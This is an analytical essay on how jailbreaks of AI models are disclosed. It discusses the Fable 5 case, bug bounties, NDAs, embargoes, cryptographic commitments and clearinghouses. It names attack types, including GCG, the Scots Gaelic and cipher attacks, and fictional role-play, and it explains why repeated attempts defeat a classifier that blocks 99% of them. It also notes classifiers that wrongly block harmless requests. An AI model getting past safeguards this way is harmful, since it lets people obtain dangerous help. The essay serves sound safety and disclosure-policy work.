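The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, much as Moussouris had predicted. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws anyway. The extra false alarms may be worthwhile if the classifier also stops more dangerous requests, but outsiders can't see enough to judge this. They would need to know what kinds of request it blocks and how often it is wrong about each.

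Private reports of a jailbreak may also never reach small developers. The finder will usually contact the company that made the model, and perhaps its largest competitors. A small company that has built a product on an open-weight model may have the same weakness. Even if the finder later publishes the general type of method, the small company may not have the staff to turn that description into a realistic test.

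Access on request helps people who know to ask and can prove who they are. FAR.AI's rules for sharing its unredacted leaderboard report, for instance, might exclude a three-person company. Sharing the material with more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

The finder could instead run the attack on the small company's product and send back only the results. The company would learn whether it had a problem, and the prompt would stay private. But the company would struggle to fix a weakness it couldn't examine, and the finder would have to retest after each attempted fix. A well-funded institute could do this, but few independent researchers could keep it up for long.

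Sanitised examples are less useful for prompts than for outputs. If a researcher removes the working parts of a template, nobody can use it to test a defence, but if they keep those parts and change only the subject, an attacker can put the harmful request back.

### Pressure on developers and false reassurance

Critics of withholding worry that it takes pressure off developers. In the Fable 5 case, a private report did lead to a new classifier in less than three weeks, but Amazon's chief executive could speak directly to the treasury secretary. A graduate student who reports a jailbreak and gets no reply has no comparable influence, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent the student from complaining in public.

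A finder can restore some of the pressure without releasing the attack by publishing the date of the private report, the models affected and the results of monthly retests. Readers who believed the finder would then see that the developer had left the flaw open. If the developer denied it, readers would again need a reviewer.

Users may also assume that a model is safe because they have never seen a jailbreak for it. Summaries can correct that impression but can also mislead. 0DIN, which keeps a private catalogue of jailbreaks, announced that 11 of them had worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. Anthropic said that none of its testers had found a universal jailbreak of the model's hacking safeguards. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's documentation, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

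All three statements can be true if the jailbreaks were narrow. But someone who read only Anthropic's statement might think the model nearly impossible to break, while someone who read only 0DIN's might think it had almost no defences. A count of jailbreaks combines trivial ones with serious ones. Without publishing any prompts, 0DIN could make its count much more informative by reporting which kinds of harm each jailbreak unlocked, how often it worked and whether weaker models gave the same help. But very detailed figures would also help attackers choose a target.

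### Reproducibility and the value of jailbreak papers

Scientists normally check a claim by repeating the experiment, and conferences have rules to make this easier. In 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, began requiring authors to share their code and data or explain why they cannot. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their main results. Authors may answer no if they give a reason, and the checklist also includes a question about how they will limit the misuse of risky data or models. Both conferences therefore let authors withhold a jailbreak if they justify the decision.

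Replication has already corrected a published jailbreak result. Souly and colleagues needed the method to repeat the Scots Gaelic attack and show that it produced mostly useless answers. If the original researchers had withheld it, their reported success rate might have gone unchallenged. Publishing a prompt doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the result, though, because the developer may change the model before they try. A reviewer who tests the attack before publication can avoid that problem.

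Some jailbreak papers may not be worth replicating. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando compares the field to researchers' long competition for higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. The first jailbreak papers showed that safeguards could fail, and later ones found new ways to make them fail. Rando argues that many papers since then exploit a known weakness slightly more often, for example by inventing another fictional scenario for the model to act out.

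Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. After an influential early paper explained how to exploit them, the important later work introduced fundamentally different attacks or new defences. But jailbreak researchers still test defences against GCG, an early automated attack, and make little use of its many slightly stronger successors. Rando says researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

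This argument is about scientific value, and it gives little support to publishing a paper with the details removed. If a paper's only contribution is a slightly higher success rate, withholding the prompts means nobody else can check it. Someone who finds a minor variant would do better to skip the paper and send the variant to the developer, who can use it to test a fix.

A paper about a new kind of weakness loses less by withholding the exact prompts, but someone still needs to verify a surprising claim because other researchers will build on it. GCG is useful as a standard test because researchers everywhere can run it, which they couldn't do with a secret attack.

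Rando's standard could also hide useful information if researchers applied it too strictly. A finding that an attack from 2023 still works on a new model adds nothing to theory, but the model's users would want to know. Researchers can report the result in a regular safety test without presenting it as a new attack.

### Proving later what someone knew earlier

Outsiders can use cryptography to check some withheld claims after the danger has passed. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with that hash.

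To make a cryptographic commitment, a researcher combines the withheld file, m, with a long random number, r, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. The researcher keeps r and m private. Later, perhaps after a repair, the researcher publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash. If it matches c, the file has not changed since the day c appeared.

The random number prevents readers from checking guesses. Without it, someone trying to rebuild a prompt of only a few words could hash thousands of possible wordings and see whether any matched.

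In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic believed but was not certain that the report it had read was the basis for the government's order. If Lutnick's letter had included a cryptographic commitment to the report, and officials had privately given Anthropic the random number used to make it, the company could have confirmed that it had the same file. Moussouris could have done the same. The check would not have shown either of them how dangerous the jailbreak was.

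Commitments can also make a private audit more reliable. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 transcripts of jailbroken conversations and publishes a separate commitment to each. An auditor picks 50 at random and asks to see them. The researcher can't replace an embarrassing transcript after learning which ones the auditor wants. If the researcher had mislabelled 10% of the transcripts as successes, the sample would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing them all.

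The auditor would still have to check that the model wrote the transcripts, because a researcher can commit to an invented conversation as easily as to a real one. The developer could compare them with its own records, but it would have to do so soon, because the records may be deleted. Anthropic, for example, requires only 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5.

Researchers could also mislead readers by making many commitments and opening only the one that turned out well. For example, they could commit to ten different predictions about which model will fail and later open only the correct one. This would be harder to hide if they listed every commitment in one public place and explained any they left unopened.

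Some files may never be safe to make public, such as a working jailbreak template for an open-weight model or correct instructions for a weapon. A cryptographic commitment lets a future reviewer confirm that such a file is the original, but the public still has to trust the reviewer's account of what it contains.

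## Who should receive the details, and for how long?

A researcher who doesn't publish a jailbreak still has to decide who should receive it. The developer needs the exact prompt to fix the flaw. Other developers' models may have the same flaw, and officials may want to know how dangerous it is. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but an unreported jailbreak may keep working until someone else finds it.

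In software, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure with an embargo, an agreed period during which the details stay private. For a jailbreak, this works well only if the developer uses the time to repair the model.

### From report to publication

The process begins with a private report to the developer, which needs the full prompt, the exact model version, the settings, and the numbers of failed and successful attempts. The developer rarely needs complete copies of the most dangerous answers, because it can run the prompt itself.

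The developer then tries to reproduce the result, which can be harder than reproducing a software flaw. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and that a flaw may disappear and return as Google adjusts a model. If an attack fails, the staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. In the last case, there is a 37% chance that all of a tester's first 100 tries would fail. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 tries.

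Once the attack works, the developer grades its severity and decides how fast to respond. Anthropic proposes to use its draft severity scale for this. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start adding temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. But a jailbreak scores lower for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a discreet finder could get a slower response than one who threatens to post it, giving finders a reason to make that threat. A developer could avoid this by basing its deadline on the score the jailbreak would receive if it leaked.

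Other companies whose models may be vulnerable also need a warning, and it is difficult to keep them all on one schedule. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security policy, describes an ordinary software flaw that the security company Wiz found in six AI programming assistants. An attacker could use it to trick users into approving dangerous changes to their files. When Wiz made the flaw public, Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed it, but two other companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, although it had added a related warning to its product nine days before Wiz's report arrived.

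When several fairly reliable companies share a deadline, at least one will often miss it. If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of finishing a repair within 90 days, the chance that all five finish is only 33%. If any are late, the finder has to choose between publishing the details, which exposes the late companies' users, and making everyone else wait.

After the repair, someone should retest the model, preferably with prompts the developer has not seen. Suppose the finder has 40 variants of the attack, gives the developer 20 to build the repair and keeps 20 for the retest. A repair that blocks only the first 20 will fail the retest. Even if the model blocks all 20 hidden variants, the true success rate of such variants could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, so a serious jailbreak should be retested with more variants.

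Publication comes last, and the results of the retest should determine how much detail the finder includes.

### Does the delay buy a repair?

Developers can sometimes block a jailbreak within weeks. After Amazon's report led to the shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the model was available again in less than three weeks.

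Developers can make this kind of repair quickly because a classifier is separate from the main model, which does not need retraining. They can also make the classifier stricter. Anthropic, for example, deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and can widen or narrow this "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but interrupts more honest users.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts can stop far fewer than 99% of attackers, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the rare cases its new classifier misses, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so someone who keeps trying risks detection.

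Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many extra false alarms the new classifier causes, but even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose users send a million programming requests a day, and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that stopped 99 of those 100 but wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of the others would interrupt about 5,000 legitimate requests a day, or about 50 for every attack it stopped.

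That tradeoff would not be worthwhile if the technique only finds software flaws that weaker models can also find, but it could be if a single success might start an epidemic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms for biology users because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

Google is less optimistic about quick repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. One method is to have a language model write many variations of each example and train a classifier on all of them. They give no figures for how well such methods work, but Anthropic's repair shows that a developer can at least block one narrow technique quickly.

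Google's view is more convincing if the goal is a model that nobody can jailbreak. FAR.AI's auditors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, and a developer could hardly fix them one at a time. But if many share a component, a classifier trained to recognise it might block those jailbreaks together.

An embargo can give a developer time to block the reported technique and its close variants. It should not last until the model has no other jailbreaks, because that may never happen.

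### Embargoes for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, but an embargo can still allow time for other defenses. Companies that host the model for customers can add a classifier to their service, and businesses that have built products on it can switch to another model. The developer can also train the next version to resist the attack.

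Neither an embargo nor the hosts' new protections affect someone who runs the old version of the model on their own computer, who can usually remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. The embargo mainly protects people from misuse of hosted services, so it should last about as long as the hosts need to add protections. After that, withholding the details does little good unless some hosts are still exposed and the jailbreak unlocks something very dangerous.

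All eight models in the MLCommons benchmark are open-weight. Maple and colleagues say that decisions about release should take account of how severe the weakness is, whether anyone can patch it, and how easily attackers could use it on other models or at scale. They keep the attack prompts, the models' answers and the scoring records in secure storage, where authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed how they implemented the attacks.

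Before publishing, MLCommons sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts. Its policy also covers notifying developers. The developer of an open-weight model could have declined publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and no model's did.

Maple and colleagues would tell developers in general terms how a model failed, but withhold the test prompts so that developers can't train the model just to pass the test. Someone who reports a jailbreak so that it can be fixed has to share the prompt, because the developer must be able to reproduce the attack. Once the developer has used a prompt to fix the model, that prompt is no longer a fair test of it.

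MLCommons has also changed its plans after hearing from child-safety experts, who said that separate results for each model would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. It now expects to publish those results in a later version.

### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The main channels are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal certain information.

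OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that a temporary program would become permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered the full reward for one prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted testers get free access to a protected model. Anthropic sets each payment using an internal scoring guide.

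Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Finders are not paid, but they may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

| Channel | Who can report a jailbreak | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA |
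| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA that also covers repaired jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's program for hacking jailbreaks | Anyone | None | No NDA, but publication must wait for an agreed date |
| Google's AI bounty | Nobody, since jailbreaks are out of scope | None | Does not apply |

OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* gives examples of unwanted submissions, such as prompts that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

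Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programs. Brown and Jaycox gave Google's reasons in 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many. They said Google would reconsider, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the dedicated program Google launched in October 2025 still excluded jailbreaks.

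Jailbreaks are hard to tell apart, which is a problem for a company that pays for each one, because a finder could change a few words and claim a second reward. OpenAI and Anthropic limit this problem by paying mainly for universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed test. The point about a user's own session is weaker, because if the user is asking for help with a weapon, the people at risk are outside the session.

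### Reports that went unanswered

One researcher's experience shows how much the reporting channel matters. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a jailbreak that affected models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI received a report through its online form on May 20 and replied within days. Its support staff thanked Rivasseau and passed the findings, including a full transcript, to the responsible teams.

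Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on May 20, but received no meaningful feedback. The only other way Rivasseau found to report a jailbreak was Anthropic's bounty program, which was accepting applications at the time. Rivasseau then began writing to researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered and promised to circulate a detailed report. Google did not reply to either of the two reports Rivasseau submitted through Gemini.

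Barton-Cooper had a similar experience with xAI in October 2025. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety email address the company gives for reports about its models, and received only an automatic reply. The report included screenshots of the model's answers, with redacted evidence that it had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. Google also has a separate legal form, on which it asks why the answer is unlawful in the user's country and warns that it may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about a single answer, and neither has a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests.

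A company that does not reply may still have read the report and fixed the flaw, so these cases are better evidence of poor communication than of inaction. But a finder who gets no reply can't agree on an embargo or tell whether it is safe to publish. Rivasseau initially withheld the findings to give the companies time, and the paper is now public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, although it later withdrew its support. This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that the worry explains why any particular report went unacknowledged, which could also happen because a team is understaffed.

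Well-connected finders have problems too. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. The developers listen to its reports but dispute how severe the flaws are, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

### What the confidentiality terms protect

OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the NDA. Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they took part. They need permission to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", the test questions, classifier details or other participants' names. They also agree that Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

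Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A working prompt could help someone cause serious harm before the repair is ready, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. The test questions concern biological threats, and publishing them would also make the test unfair. Details of a classifier could help attackers avoid it. Even a repaired jailbreak may work again after small changes or still work on another company's model.

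These reasons justify keeping prompts and answers private, perhaps for a long time, but not stopping a finder from saying, after the repair, that a jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to fix it. A permanent ban on sharing that information mainly protects the company's reputation. The terms also leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

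Users of the forum Hacker News complained that people who sign OpenAI's agreement have no recourse if the company rejects their submission. There is little reason to keep a rejected jailbreak secret if it is too trivial for a reward, but if it is dangerous enough to keep secret, the finder should be able to ask someone independent to review the rejection.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between Anthropic's two programs reflects outside pressure, because the open one followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. That may be true, but the programs also cover different subjects. A software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous. Stricter rules for biological prompts and answers would make sense even if the pressure had been the same.

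Strict terms can also drive away people who find jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead of signing an NDA. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator had earlier published a working prompt for GPT-5.2. In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, while doubting that publishing it would add danger. Withholding it is consistent with that doubt because it leaves the option to publish later, whereas publication can't be undone. But withholding a jailbreak doesn't lead to a repair unless the finder also tells the developer.

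### Sharing beyond one company

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but should let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. The NDAs should also let finders inform governments and other affected developers. Each company should publish its grading rules in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and ideally let finders appeal to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover hacking and weapons. Developers should also regularly share jailbreak data and defences with one another.

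The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged an information-sharing agreement for this last purpose among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume that the others will hear about it. Companies outside the Forum may not hear about it at all.

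Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. It would check the identity of anyone reporting a jailbreak, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers supply, and report how long each model took to fix.

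A single clearinghouse could save finders from negotiating with every company separately, and no developer could bury a report. Its large collection of working jailbreaks would also make it an attractive target for thieves, a risk it could reduce by deleting prompts it no longer needs for repairs or retests. Identity checks might discourage people who prefer to work under a pseudonym, as Pliny does, so the clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying a reward.

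FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, is a first step in this direction. It is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). When it launched on July 1, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

One reporting route leads to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosure since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security staff use to track software flaws, though Rivasseau notes that jailbreaks do not normally receive one. CERT/CC can contact companies that a lone researcher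 could not reach, but the system depends on AI developers choosing to take part.

Governments are also starting to receive jailbreak details. Anthropic has promised to tell American officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. It will also join a clearinghouse that a June 2026 executive order created to coordinate the repair of software flaws. *Policy Pulse* quotes Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, warning that the clearinghouse might collect information and hold meetings but stall over the hard decisions. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could fail in the same way if it had no power to set deadlines.

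### When the embargo should end

Software researchers often use a 90-day deadline, but no single period suits every jailbreak. If a developer blocks a technique in three weeks and the hidden variants fail in the retest, the finder has little reason to wait the remaining ten weeks before describing the method in general terms. The exact prompt should stay private longer if it still works on another company's model.

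The decision is harder when a developer has done nothing by the deadline. In software, the threat of publication puts pressure on the company, but publishing a jailbreak prompt that could help someone build a weapon would also endanger people who had no part in the delay. The finder could instead give the details to more organisations in stages, starting with CERT/CC or a government institute, and tell the public only that the developer has not fixed a serious flaw.

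Harmful outputs need a separate rule from prompts because they stay dangerous after the developer fixes the model. The end of an embargo on the prompt doesn't justify publishing them.
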